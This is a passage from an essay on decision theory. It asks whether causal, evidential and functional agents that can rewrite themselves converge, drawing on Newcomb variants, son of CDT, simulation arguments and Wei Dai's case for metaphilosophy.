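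Causal theorists can answer the charge that this behaviour is irrational. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Simon Burgess and James Joyce both accept that a rational agent's preferences about its own choices may be inconsistent over time. In a passage that Arbital quotes, Joyce imagines a causal agent, Rachel, who admits that she would have been richer as the type of person who leaves the $1,000 behind. He argues that in wishing to be that type, she is wishing for the options such people get, and need not approve of their choice. A blackmailed agent could likewise wish it had been built differently and still maintain that, given how it was built, the patch would only have cost it money.

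That may be right about rationality, but it supports Soares and Fallenstein's claim about successors. If the causal theorist is correct to decline the patch, a causal agent's successor will still pay in cases where an FDT agent would never receive a demand because it would refuse.

### Predictions older than the agent

An agent cannot always escape the problem by rewriting itself at the first moment of its existence. In Meacham's case, the predictor makes its prediction before the agent is born, so a commitment made at birth comes too late to influence it.

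The same holds for the case Cooper and colleagues discuss, in which the prediction is based on genes. The causal formula favours taking both boxes from any standpoint after birth and one box from a standpoint before it, while the evidential formula favours one box from either. The description "the policy a causal agent would have committed to" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies when the agent would have committed.

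Meacham considers whether a similar case counts against EDT. In this case, the agent is born already knowing what is in the boxes. An evidential agent then takes both boxes and ends up poor, even if it can bind itself from birth. He replies that this agent never expected one-boxing to make it rich, since it always believed that the opaque box was empty. The causal agent in his first case still binds itself to taking both boxes, even though it doesn't know whether the opaque box is full and agrees that agents that take one box generally leave with much more.

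Even an agent that rewrites itself at its first opportunity can be too late, because it cannot influence copies, scans or predictions that were made before then.

### Son of CDT and its descendants

According to Arbital, the moment when the causal agent wrote its successor's code has "magical significance" for that successor, called son of CDT. In Newcomb's problem, son of CDT takes one box if the predictor examined son of CDT itself, but takes both if the predictor examined the original causal agent and worked out what successor it would build.

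Any agents the successor builds will inherit the same moment, because the successor judges their design from that moment. Suppose a causal agent writes a successor at 7am, and the successor builds a new agent at noon. If a predictor scanned the successor at 10am, the 7am rewrite helped to cause what the predictor learned. Judged from 7am, the new agent does better by taking one box when it faces that predictor, so the successor builds it to do so. A causal agent that had waited until noon to rewrite itself would treat the 10am scan as already settled.

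| Predictor relies on a scan made at | 6am | 10am | 2pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor written by CDT at 7am | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Agent built by that successor at noon | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Successor first written by CDT at noon | two boxes | two boxes | one box |

Two agents that started with the same theory and the same values can therefore differ permanently because one rewrote itself five hours earlier.

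The cut-off also affects how successors treat one another. Arbital describes a selfish agent that is cloned before 7am. At 7am, the agent and its clone both gain the ability to rewrite themselves. They adopt identical decision theories, then defect against each other. If the cloning had happened after the rewrite, they would have cooperated, even though their code matches in both cases.

### Correlations before and after 7am

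Arbital describes son of CDT as "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am". Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories, including FDT, that tell an agent to choose as though it controlled the output of its decision procedure. Arbital's summary has become a popular description of what a causal agent turns into. Forum users have raised several objections to it, some of which succeed.

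One objection starts with a causal agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. The agent can keep its code, become the hybrid that the summary describes, or become a pure LDT agent. LDT agents tend to get the million even from predictors that made their predictions before 7am, so an agent that wants the most paperclips should choose the pure version.

But the causal agent compares only what its choice would cause. Let p be the probability that such a predictor has already filled the opaque box. In that problem, creating a pure LDT successor is worth p × $1,000,000 and creating the hybrid is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so by the causal formula the hybrid buys more paperclips. The objection would work if the predictor looked again after the rewrite and changed the contents of the box, but then the prediction would no longer predate the rewrite.

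The agent has a motive to write an exception for old predictions into otherwise uniform code, contrary to a related objection. The exception is worth $1,000 for each Newcomb problem the agent expects to face in which the prediction was made before the rewrite. Whether this is enough depends on the drawbacks of adding the exception. An agent that sees only a one in a million chance of ever meeting such a predictor values the exception at a tenth of a cent, and might leave it out to keep its code simple.

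The exception also matters only if the agent can write it. Soares and Fallenstein assume that the agent can choose any procedure, but suppose it can only keep CDT or adopt LDT. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, switching gains $979,000 in each Newcomb problem where the predictor reads the new code, and loses $1,000 in each where the prediction was made before the switch. A causal agent would therefore switch unless it expected more than 979 problems of the second kind for every one of the first. It would then treat old and new predictions alike, as an agent that started with LDT would.

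A better objection is that the successor's choice depends on whether the 7am rewrite causally affects the prediction, and the time of the prediction is only a convenient stand-in for this. Suppose a predictor works out at 9am what the agent will do by reading an archived copy of its code from 6:59. The prediction comes after the rewrite, but the rewrite has no effect on it, so the successor takes both boxes. It also takes both boxes if the predictor has never seen the agent's code and relies on how agents of that type usually behave.

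Many predictions will depend partly on the new code. Suppose the predictor reads the new code with probability w and otherwise uses the archived copy, and that it predicts perfectly from either. Adopting a policy of taking one box then causes an expected gain of w × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so the successor should take one box if w is greater than one in a thousand. In Retro Blackmail the threshold is much higher. If the agent is certain that its old code will lead the researcher to release the virus, installing the patch is worth −$150 million × (1 − w) and declining it is worth −$100 million, so the agent accepts only if w is greater than one-third. A small chance that someone will read the new code is therefore enough to hide the successor's origin in some problems but not in others.

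The word "formed" is also hard to apply to some correlations. Two civilisations, too far apart to have influenced each other, might happen to build AI systems that reason in the same way. If the systems met and played a prisoner's dilemma without examining each other's code, their choices would be correlated, but nothing would have formed the correlation before or after 7am. An LDT agent that recognised the connection would cooperate, while a successor following the rule of Soares and Fallenstein would defect, because its code would have no causal effect on the other system's choice. The code would have an effect if the other system read it before moving.

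Finally, some people doubt that the successor would follow LDT about anything. A causal agent with enough computing power could replace itself with an enormous table listing what to do after every possible observation, chosen at 7am for its causal consequences. A successor that followed this table would take one box whenever the predictor had read the table, without representing any logical connections. This objection corrects the summary's account of how the successor thinks without changing the predicted behaviour. It would be more accurate to say that the successor carries out the policy whose adoption at 7am had the best expected causal effects.

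### The possibility of being the simulation

The causal theorist can also challenge the claim that old predictions are beyond the agent's influence. An agent that may be the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to act in the way the predictor rewards. In Newcomb's problem, a probability of about one in a thousand of being the simulation is enough to favour taking one box.

This could rescue the agent in Retro Blackmail. Suppose it assigns a probability of one-half to being a simulation that the researcher is running from the original code, and expects any other instance to decline the patch and pay. If it is the simulation, accepting the patch keeps the virus from being released and saves the real agent $100 million. If it is the real agent, accepting costs $50 million. The expected gain is 0.5 × $100 million − 0.5 × $50 million = $25 million, so CDT now recommends accepting. For this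 to work, the agent must assign a probability of more than one-third to being the simulation, and it must care about the real agent's money even if it is simulated.

The same reasoning applies to a prediction made before the agent's birth, if the predictor made it by simulating the agent's later life. An agent that reasons this way doesn't have to rewrite itself to do well on such predictions.

To investigate how far the idea extends, Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time because it tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. Some philosophers would say the agent has a one-quarter probability of being in the simulation, since tails has a probability of one-half and the agent is then equally likely to be real or simulated. Others would say one-third, because the agent could be in three positions with the same expected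 frequency: real after heads, real after tails, and simulated after tails. CDT recommends taking one box on either answer. Cooper and colleagues use the second approach, which they call Generalised Thirding, for their general results.

They model a predictor, or a twin, as something whose behaviour depends on the probabilities with which the agent chooses its acts. In some cases the dependence works exactly as if the other party ran a fixed number of simulations of the agent and responded to what the simulations did. They prove that a causal agent in such a case can settle on a policy if and only if shifting probability towards any one act would change the policy's expected utility, as calculated in advance, at an initial rate that is zero or negative. The policy that is best in advance must meet this condition, because no change can improve on it.

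The result also holds for any dependence that is differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined rate of change at every point. If the dependence is only continuous, simulations can approximate it more and more closely, and some sequence of policies acceptable to CDT in these approximations approaches the best policies for the original problem.

But a policy can pass the test without being the best one. In one of their examples, a bank robber called Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin, Theodora. Theodora takes a drug that erases her memory and has to decide twice. If Theodora cooperates both times, Dorothea gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Theodora defects even once, Dorothea gets 0 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Theodora tends to choose as Dorothea does, but is less decisive.

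Cooper and colleagues represent each of Theodora's decisions as three simulations of Dorothea. Theodora does what the majority of them do with a probability of five-sixths, and the opposite otherwise. There are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns a probability of 6/7 to being simulated. She can then settle on any of three policies:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected utility in advance |
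|---|---|
| about 0.88 | about 2.19 |
| 0 | about 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | about 1.68 |

The first policy is the best available, and the last is the worst. The last passes the test because expected utility is flat at its lowest point, just as at its highest. Always defecting also passes, because when Dorothea almost never cooperates, cooperating slightly more often hardly affects Theodora. A causal agent that believes it may be a simulation could therefore adopt the policy it would have chosen by committing early, or stay with one it would have avoided.

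The results also require the other party's behaviour to vary without jumps. A predictor's behaviour jumps if, for example, it fills the box only when the agent's probability of taking one box reaches some threshold. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with a jump, no reasonable set of beliefs about where the agent might be would allow CDT to recommend the policy that is best in advance. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, accepts that its choice affects what that copy does, and gives no probability to being somewhere it could not be. They also have to assume that a party acting more than once randomises independently each time.

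An agent may know too much for the argument to work. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours, each can tell from its shoes which twin it is. Neither then has an ordinary reason to think that its choice might be the other's, although their choices are as closely related as before. To avoid this problem, Cooper and colleagues allow an agent to give some probability to being in a position where it would see something other than what it actually sees.

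The same difficulty arises when the predictor doesn't simulate anyone. It might be a researcher who proves from the original code that the agent will pay, or a geneticist who relies on a statistical link between a gene and taking both boxes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, since behavior or function alone may determine what counts as the agent. A causal agent that accepts this has much less need to leave CDT. One that believes it is the flesh-and-blood chooser, or the program actually running on the trading floor, will still decline the patch.

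## The view that the endpoint depends on the problems an agent expects

On this view, what a causal agent rewrites itself into depends on the world it thinks it lives in. The agent chooses the code with the best expected effects, and to work those out it has to estimate which problems it will meet and what other parties will reward. Two causal agents with the same values could rewrite themselves at the same moment and still end up with different successors, because one expects to meet Newcomb predictors and the other doesn't. Evidential agents could end up with different successors for the same reason.

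This fits Skyrms's point, which Meacham quotes, that whether a rule recommends itself depends on the series of problems. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in his early work. He calls a problem action-determined if its payoffs depend only on acts the agent has actually taken, and argues that no agent can outperform a causal agent on such problems. (Eve's infinitely divided apple looks like an exception.) A causal agent that expects only action-determined problems can keep its code. It has a reason to change if it expects problems whose payoffs also depend on what kind of choice it is going to make, as in Newcomb's problem.

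### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz argues that an agent can lose by becoming a one-boxer, even though one-boxers do better in Newcomb's original problem. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the agent again faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box or both. This time a demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in the original problem. The demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it concluded that the agent would take both boxes there, and nothing if it concluded that the agent would take only the opaque box.

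Every sensible agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, because its choice there affects only whether it gets the extra $1,000. One of Schwarz's readers asked whether an FDT agent could bind itself to take one box in Newcomb's problem and two in Newcomb's Revenge. It could, but the demon in Newcomb's Revenge would still leave the opaque box empty.

| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
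| Agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Suppose an agent expects to face Newcomb's problem with probability p and Newcomb's Revenge with probability q. The predictor and the demon never make mistakes, and both will read whatever code the agent writes tonight. Becoming a one-boxer gains $999,000 in the first problem and loses $1,000,000 in the second, so it pays only if:

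999,000p > 1,000,000q

If Newcomb's problem and the other problem each have a probability of one-half, a one-boxer expects $500,500 and a two-boxer expects $501,000. The agent should therefore become a one-boxer only if Newcomb's problem is at least about 1.001 times as likely as the other.

Errors hardly change this ratio if the predictor and the demon are equally accurate. At 99% accuracy, an agent that becomes a one-boxer gains $979,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses $980,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. If the demon were right only 60% of the time, being a two-boxer would be worth only $200,000 more in Newcomb's Revenge. With the predictor still 99% accurate, the agent should then become a one-boxer unless Newcomb's Revenge were nearly five times as likely as Newcomb's problem.

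If Newcomb's Revenge is the more likely problem, the causal agent can keep its code, but the evidential agent has to change. An evidential agent takes one box whenever it faces Newcomb's problem, and the demon can foresee this. So before the demon reads its code, the evidential agent would add a rule to take both boxes.

| Likelier problem | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | rewrites itself to take one box | keeps its code |
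| Newcomb's Revenge | keeps its code | rewrites itself to take both boxes |

Schwarz says that FDT agents do worse in Newcomb's Revenge because they are one-boxers. That is true of an agent that considers Newcomb's problem in isolation. But a UDT 1.1 agent chooses a single policy to cover all the problems in its prior, so if its prior made Newcomb's Revenge the more likely of the two, it would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem without rewriting itself.

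Which disposition is better depends on the stakes of each problem as well as its probability. Pruss (2010), in *Is there a cost to two-boxing in Newcomb cases?*, imagines a two-boxing philosopher who becomes a dictator and kills everyone who isn't disposed to take both boxes. If an agent values its life at $10 million, and a one-boxing disposition gains $979,000 in Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the better disposition when the dictator is more than about a tenth as likely as the predictor. Pruss concludes that causal and evidential theorists are in the same position, since each theory's followers would do better in some worlds with the disposition the other theory recommends.

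An agent can escape the trade-off only if it can tell the Newcomb problem the demon asks about from the one it will really face. It could then write code that takes one box in the real problem and both in the demon's, collecting $1,000,000 from the predictor and $1,001,000 from the demon.

### Rewards for choosing alphabetically

The demon in Newcomb's Revenge cares about what the agent would choose, but other parties might care about how it chooses, like the predictor that rewards only agents that follow alphabetical decision theory. In a harsher version that Yudkowsky describes, a superintelligent being offers a parent box A, which holds $1,000, or box B, which holds $2,000, and will kill the parent's three-year-old daughter unless the parent picks box A because it comes first in the alphabet. The being monitors the parent's thoughts, so taking box A to save the child does not count.

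An agent that can edit its code can avoid this problem by adding an exception. In Yudkowsky's example, the exception covers one hour on the morning of 3 July 2109, when the agent will choose between labelled boxes alphabetically without calculating consequences. It still maximises expected utility at all other times.

An agent that expected such demands every day, from parties it could not identify in advance, might do better to convert completely, but it might then be unable to convert back. Yudkowsky remarks, half in jest, that no decision theory comes before "alphabetical" in the alphabet, so an alphabetical agent choosing a decision theory would keep its own. Two agents that began with CDT could therefore end up with permanently different decision theories if one expected a single alphabetical reward and the other expected thousands.

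### Is son of CDT one algorithm?

In 2018, Yudkowsky discussed this with Michael Cohen, who doubted that it mattered whether an advanced AI system started with CDT. Yudkowsky said that son of CDT is a particular algorithm, which causal agents should build "in a pretty convergent way", and that its properties are as well defined as those of CDT itself. (The two were arguing about whether other agents could exploit a causal agent's successor in bargaining.)

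Cohen disagreed, saying that son of CDT "could be literally anything" because the successor a causal agent builds depends on empirical facts, such as which adversaries are likely to exist. The agent will consider every successor it could build, so if those adversaries would treat some kind of successor well, it will choose that kind.

Yudkowsky and Cohen may have been talking about different things. All causal agents would choose a successor by the rule Soares and Fallenstein derived, which supports Yudkowsky. But the policy this rule gives depends on which problems and adversaries the agent expects when it rewrites itself, so agents with different beliefs will get different policies, which supports Cohen.

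Yudkowsky could answer that the successors might still share an algorithm. Each could store the beliefs its parent held when it rewrote itself, and use the rule to work out its response to each problem as it arises. The successors would then run the same program on different data. This works if other parties respond only to what the successors do, not to how they decide. If a predictor gives a large enough reward to agents that choose by alphabetical order, an agent following the rule would rewrite itself into code that doesn't contain the rule.

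Cohen's "literally anything" is also too strong. A causal agent never chooses code whose expected effects are worse than those of other code it could have written. For example, it will not write code that pays $1,000 in a Newcomb problem to influence a prediction made from its old code, unless it expects someone who reads the new code to reward this or the exception is too much trouble to write. Many successors are possible because many rewards are possible, but an agent's beliefs about those rewards narrow the range considerably.

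### Problems the agent doesn't expect

Sometimes even a complete list of an agent's beliefs won't determine its successor. Let P(d) be the probability that the agent will face problem d, and V(c, d) the value of having code c in that problem. If the choice of code doesn't affect which problems arise, the value of c is:

Σ P(d) × V(c, d)

A problem with zero probability adds nothing to this sum, whatever the code does in it. Pieces of code that differ only in how they handle such problems therefore tie, and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another.

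Suppose a causal agent is certain that it will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow and no unusual problems after that. It considers a patch for tomorrow only, a rule for all Newcomb problems, and a complete switch to FDT. Each has an expected payoff of $990,000 if the predictor is right 99% of the time. After the rewrite, the agent unexpectedly meets a second Newcomb predictor, which has read the new code, and then plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself made after the rewrite.

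| Rewrite | Newcomb's problem tomorrow | Unexpected Newcomb problem | Unexpected twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box tomorrow, otherwise CDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 |
| One box in every Newcomb problem, otherwise CDT | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |

The agent had no reason to care about the last two columns when it made its choice. It might have decided by picking the code that was shortest or needed the least compute, but which code that is depends on the agent's hardware and programming language, not its decision theory.

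With enough warning, the agent with the narrow patch could patch itself again before the second predictor read its code. An agent that kept doing this would accumulate exceptions, and its code would reflect the order in which it learned about new problems. A general rule covers problems that arise without warning, but an agent will accept its drawbacks for that protection only if it thinks such problems might arise.

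Requiring the agent to give every possible problem at least a tiny probability would remove the ties, because every response would then affect the agent's expected payoff. But the break-even calculation depends on the ratio of p to q, however small they are. If the agent gives Newcomb's problem a probability of two in a trillion and Newcomb's Revenge one in a trillion, it should become a one-boxer, and if it swaps those numbers, it should not. Few agents would have evidence for either figure, so a nearly arbitrary feature of the prior would decide the result.

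An agent could also keep its decision theory and change what it wants. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers a prisoner called Twinky and her clone. Each gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish causal agent confesses. But if Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she judges her options by their combined sentence. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if Twinky also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse, so a causal agent with these concerns has good reason to stay silent.

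Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal agent that cares what happens to others. Similarly, an agent proud enough to prefer exposure to paying would be a poor target for blackmail. A selfish causal agent about to be copied might therefore give itself new values instead of a new decision theory. Either change would prepare it for the twin prisoner's dilemma, but the two could lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. For example, an agent that cares about its twin might give it money, while a selfish FDT agent would have no such reason to.

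### Spohn's standing commitment

If narrow patches fail when an agent has no warning, perhaps a rational agent should already be committed to taking only one box before it has heard of Newcomb's problem. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, reaches a similar position while claiming to remain within CDT. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to think that causal theorists were being self-pitying when they complained that the predictor rewards irrationality.

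Spohn starts with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay an agent $10,000 if, by midnight, it intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make the agent sick for a few hours. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether the agent drinks. At noon, the agent will have no reason to drink, so it seems unable to form the intention the night before.

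Spohn replies that the agent can make its decision before midnight, and that a real decision includes a resolve not to reconsider. The decision then causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Because $10,000 is worth more to the agent than avoiding a few hours of sickness, CDT recommends deciding to drink. In Spohn's treatment of Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision likewise causes both the prediction and the choice of boxes, so deciding to take one box has the better effects.

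One objection is that an agent in Newcomb's problem may not hear of the boxes until after the prediction, when it is standing in front of them. Spohn suggests that the agent may have been committed to taking one box all along and only discovers this when it deliberates. He compares this to believing that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

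Schwarz takes Spohn to be recommending that we all commit in advance to taking one box, even if we don't expect to face Newcomb's problem, and offers Newcomb's Revenge as the reason not to. The objection seems right for an agent choosing its commitments. In Spohn's models, a decision can have effects besides the act it leads to, and one of these could be whether a Revenge demon puts money in its box. If the model includes both problems, a standing commitment to one box is worth $979,000p − $980,000q at 99% accuracy. CDT then recommends the commitment if p is at least slightly larger than q, which is the same condition as before.

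### Whether fairness rules these cases out

A defender of convergence might set aside Newcomb's Revenge and alphabetical rewards as unfair. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) excludes problems in which the reward refers to the agent's decision theory, because they are poor tests of a theory. If someone poisoned all the patients who received a flu treatment, and no others, a placebo would outperform the treatment, but this would not be evidence about how well the treatment works. Similarly, a demon that kills everyone who uses CDT is no evidence against CDT. Greene's rule allows Newcomb's problem because the predictor rewards a predicted choice, whichever theory leads to it.

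Greene's test excludes alphabetical rewards but not Newcomb's Revenge, where the demon also responds only to a predicted choice. Yudkowsky and Soares use a narrower definition that does exclude it. They require the outcome to depend only on what the agent does, or would do, in the dilemma at hand, but the Revenge demon responds to what the agent would do in a different dilemma.

Schwarz finds Newcomb's Revenge no less fair than Newcomb's problem. The demon in effect gives a million dollars to anyone it believes to be a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem, and to anyone it believes to be a two-boxer in Newcomb's Revenge. He also objects that causal theorists can say Newcomb's problem fails the narrower definition of fairness too, because the outcome depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz allows that FDT agents may do better in many fair problems on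 some reading of "fair", but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

The narrower definition picks out a real difference. An agent can earn the million in Newcomb's problem by making the choice the predictor rewards, while nothing it chooses within Newcomb's Revenge will earn the demon's million. But joining the two problems removes this difference. Suppose an agent knows that it will face Newcomb's problem on Monday and that a demon will fill Tuesday's opaque box only if it predicts that the agent will take both boxes on Monday. The outcome depends only on choices the agent makes within the combined problem. With perfect predictions, taking one box on Monday brings a two-day total of $1,001,000, and taking both brings $1,002,000. So a fixed rule of taking one box can be a mistake even in a fair problem. An FDT agent that understood the whole arrangement would take both boxes on Monday.

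The more serious difficulty is that fairness is a standard for judging decision theories, whereas an agent choosing its successor has to plan for the problems it expects, whether or not they are fair. It loses as much money to an unfair demon as to a fair one. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says he would think badly of any decision procedure that refused to modify itself under a desperate enough threat. Later theorems about which theories leave themselves unchanged can take fairness as a premise, but an agent may still face unfair problems.

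Restricting the problems to fair ones may still not single out one best theory. Greene suspects that no decision theory does best in every case that passes his tests. A forum post, *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory*, adds that it is easy to construct problems that punish FDT agents but not causal ones.

### How common each kind of problem is

A better reply is that problems like Newcomb's are common and problems like Newcomb's Revenge are rare. One of Schwarz's readers makes this case in a comment on his post about binding. People often decide whether to trust someone by judging whether that person would take advantage of them if given the chance. A trustworthy person gives up a small gain from cheating and receives the much larger benefits of being trusted. It is hard to think of everyday cases in which people reward someone for being disposed to betray them.

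Schwarz partly agrees. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he says that situations with the structure of blackmail or a twin prisoner's dilemma are arguably common, and were throughout our evolutionary history. He grants that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes with FDT in a world like ours. But he thinks that Newcomb's problem itself practically never arises, and that a causal agent with suitable concerns can handle the common cases. Another comment on the binding post notes that real people care about integrity and their reputations, so the payoffs in everyday life may not have the structure of Newcomb's problem.

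None of them offers figures, but the reader's claim about trust is plausible. If it is right, p is much larger than q for most agents in a world like ours, and those agents have good reason to adopt a policy of being trustworthy when others can predict them. Their successors would then be more alike because the agents live in similar worlds and know it, as one would expect if the endpoint depends on the problems an agent anticipates.

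### What shared expectations would settle

Suppose a causal agent and an evidential agent expect the same problems, with the same probabilities, stakes and rewards from each party. If they also meet the other conditions under which early commitment brings such agents together, they will rank every possible rewrite the same way. Both will become one-boxers if Newcomb's problem is likely enough, two-boxers if Newcomb's Revenge is likely enough, and alphabetical agents if the rewards for being one are large enough. They will agree even if some of the problems are unfair. A causal agent may therefore end up closer to an evidential agent that shares its expectations than to another causal agent that doesn't.

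If the predictor and the demon have already scanned both agents, shared expectations may not be enough to make the agents converge. The causal agent's rewrite can no longer affect what is in the boxes, so it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem whatever p and q are. An evidential agent choosing a policy in advance still treats that policy as evidence about both scans. It commits to taking both boxes, as the causal agent does, if Newcomb's Revenge is sufficiently likely, but to taking one box if Newcomb's problem is.

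Two agents that expect the same problems may still write different code, because each is indifferent between programs that differ only on problems it rules out. If both rule out a prisoner's dilemma with a twin, for example, their code may respond to it differently, and neither has made a mistake by its own standards. To end up with the same code, they would also need a common way of breaking ties, such as choosing the shortest program, and neither CDT nor EDT provides one.

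## The view that agents converge by argument and not by self-modification

On this view, agents that start with different decision theories would converge because arguments change their minds, as sometimes happens with people. Spohn was a committed two-boxer for decades before he concluded that a rational agent takes one box. Causal and evidential agents that expect the same problems may also choose the same rewrite, but neither has to change its mind about decision theory to do so.

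In an instrumental self-modification, the agent uses its present theory to rank the possible replacements. After a philosophical revision, the agent judges everything by the new theory, including the revision itself, even if the change is a loss by the old one.

One commenter on the forum LessWrong saw no difference in principle between converging by argument and by self-modification. The commenter argued that every agent that follows timeless decision theory must have developed from something that didn't, so a causal agent that rewrites itself is like a child who doesn't understand the theory but follows it as an adult. If both end up with the same code, a predictor that reads the code will treat them alike. But a causal agent writing its own successor has a reason to include an exception for predictions made before the rewrite. Nobody used CDT to choose what the child would grow up to believe,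 so there is no reason for the adult's theory to contain a similar exception for predictions made during childhood.

### One agent, two routes

Suppose it is 7am, and a causal agent will face two Newcomb predictors this afternoon, each right 99% of the time. The early predictor scanned the agent at 6am, and the late one will scan it at 8am. The agent can edit its code now. It could also read a paper defending FDT, which might convince it.

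If the agent uses CDT to decide how to edit its code, it will take one box from the late predictor and both boxes from the early one. If the paper convinces the agent, it will take one box from each. The early predictor is usually right about the afternoon's choice, so it will usually have foreseen whatever happens at 7am.

| At 7am | Early predictor | Late predictor | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
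| Nothing changes | both boxes, $11,000 | both boxes, $11,000 | $22,000 |
| The agent edits itself by CDT | both boxes, $11,000 | one box, $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The paper convinces the agent | one box, $990,000 | one box, $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

A causal agent doesn't compare these totals, because it treats the early predictor's box as already full or already empty. It therefore expects to end up $1,000 poorer if it is convinced than if it keeps the edit. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the paper would convince it and override the edit, it will pay up to $500 to avoid reading the paper, much as the causal agent in Retro Blackmail pays to avoid the patch.

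If the agent couldn't edit its code, it would want to read the paper. Being convinced would gain it $979,000 from the late predictor and cost it $1,000 with the early one, so a 50% chance of being convinced is worth $489,000. The agent would therefore have an instrumental reason to seek out an argument, like someone who joins a church in the hope of coming to believe. If the paper convinces the agent, the change is still a philosophical revision, because the agent now accepts a different standard.

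Argument can also make an agent poorer. An evidential agent averages $1,980,000 from the two predictors. If a causal theorist convinces it at 7am, its average falls to $1,001,000 if it can edit itself before the 8am scan, and to $22,000 if it can't. So the hope that agents will converge by argument depends on there being good arguments and on the agents recognising them, not on each agent moving towards whatever pays best.

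### Wei Dai's case for doing philosophy

Eli Tyre, a former instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality, recently asked on LessWrong why the early Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to find the correct decision theory before anyone built a highly advanced AI. The institute expected such a system to find and replace flawed components of itself, and Tyre saw no reason the system's decision theory should be an exception. The system could notice that its theory left it open to exploitation, look for a better one as the institute's researchers were doing, and adopt it.

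Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, replied that Tyre might mean either of two things. A system might use its current decision theory to reason about its own flaws, in which case it is modifying itself instrumentally and, if it began with CDT, will build son of CDT. Or it might reason about its flaws as a philosopher does. Dai thinks an AI would ideally solve decision theory in this second way, and he was unsure why the institute had not taken a similar position.

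In 2019 Dai had gone further, writing that decision theory as a philosophical subject sits one level above what even UDT tries to be, and that metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it, sits one level above that. He argued that any decision theory people devise may have a flaw that others can exploit, perhaps in how it bargains or how quickly it makes commitments. He therefore thought it dangerous to put superhuman amounts of computation into anything except philosophy, at least until philosophical work gave a reason to do otherwise. So he does not treat UDT, which he proposed, as the point where reflection must stop.

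He also regards bad philosophy as a serious risk. He worries less about an AI choosing CDT or son of CDT than about it making a subtler mistake, such as simulating another agent for too long before bargaining with it. An agent could make this mistake even if it got every standard example in decision theory right. Suppose two agents must divide $10, and one plans to simulate the other thoroughly and then make the best reply to whatever it finds. The other can foresee this, so it gains by committing to refuse anything less than $9. The simulator discovers the commitment and settles for $1. If it had stopped simulating early and irrevocably demanded $5, the other agent would have done best to accept.

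One forum comment suggests that different agents might come to agree because a civilisation may be unable to become truly powerful unless it can do philosophy and act on the results. The commenter was very unsure about this, but gave the example of the West, which philosophy helped by inventing logic and science. These examples support the idea only partly, because people could test scientific methods by whether the predictions came true, but causal and evidential theorists can agree about who gets rich in Newcomb's problem and still disagree about who chose well.

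Dai says that solving the problem of how people should reflect on their values seems to need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. He once had some hope of easy progress, and in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* he guessed that very few people had ever thought seriously about the subject. More recently, he has described his outlook as pessimistic and has called for more philosophers to work on the problems that AI raises. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with him, discusses the worry that AI systems will fall dangerously behind in philosophy as they improve at coding, mathematics and science.

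A reader of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, another of Dai's posts, complained that the concept of metaphilosophy is hopelessly broad, because anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up doing it. That seems a fair complaint about a research programme, but it is a weaker objection to the claim about convergence. Agents must be able to reason well about decision theory for that claim to hold, but nobody has to be able to say in general what good philosophical reasoning is.

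### Yudkowsky's doubts

Yudkowsky rejected this kind of plan in 2012. He argued that a philosophical problem is hard because nobody knows which procedure would output the right answer, and that people who had the procedure could probably work out the answer themselves with fairly little computing power. He compared the plan to a program that supposedly needs a thousand CPU-years to solve the problem of free will. He accepted that such a program was possible in principle, but thought people probably couldn't know that a computation would solve a problem they didn't know how to solve themselves.

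Dai has noted that he argued the opposite in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). The history of decision theory gives him some support. Philosophers noticed that two ways of calculating expected utility give different answers to Newcomb's problem, and later writers proposed theories that fit neither, without having a procedure for solving such problems. A machine might also have whatever ability they used, even if its builders couldn't describe it. But the builders would then have to trust an ability they didn't understand, which was Yudkowsky's main worry. The same history also shows how slowly arguments lead people to agree. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that FDT appears to avoid all known weaknesses of CDT and EDT, but Schwarz rejected the theory that same year.

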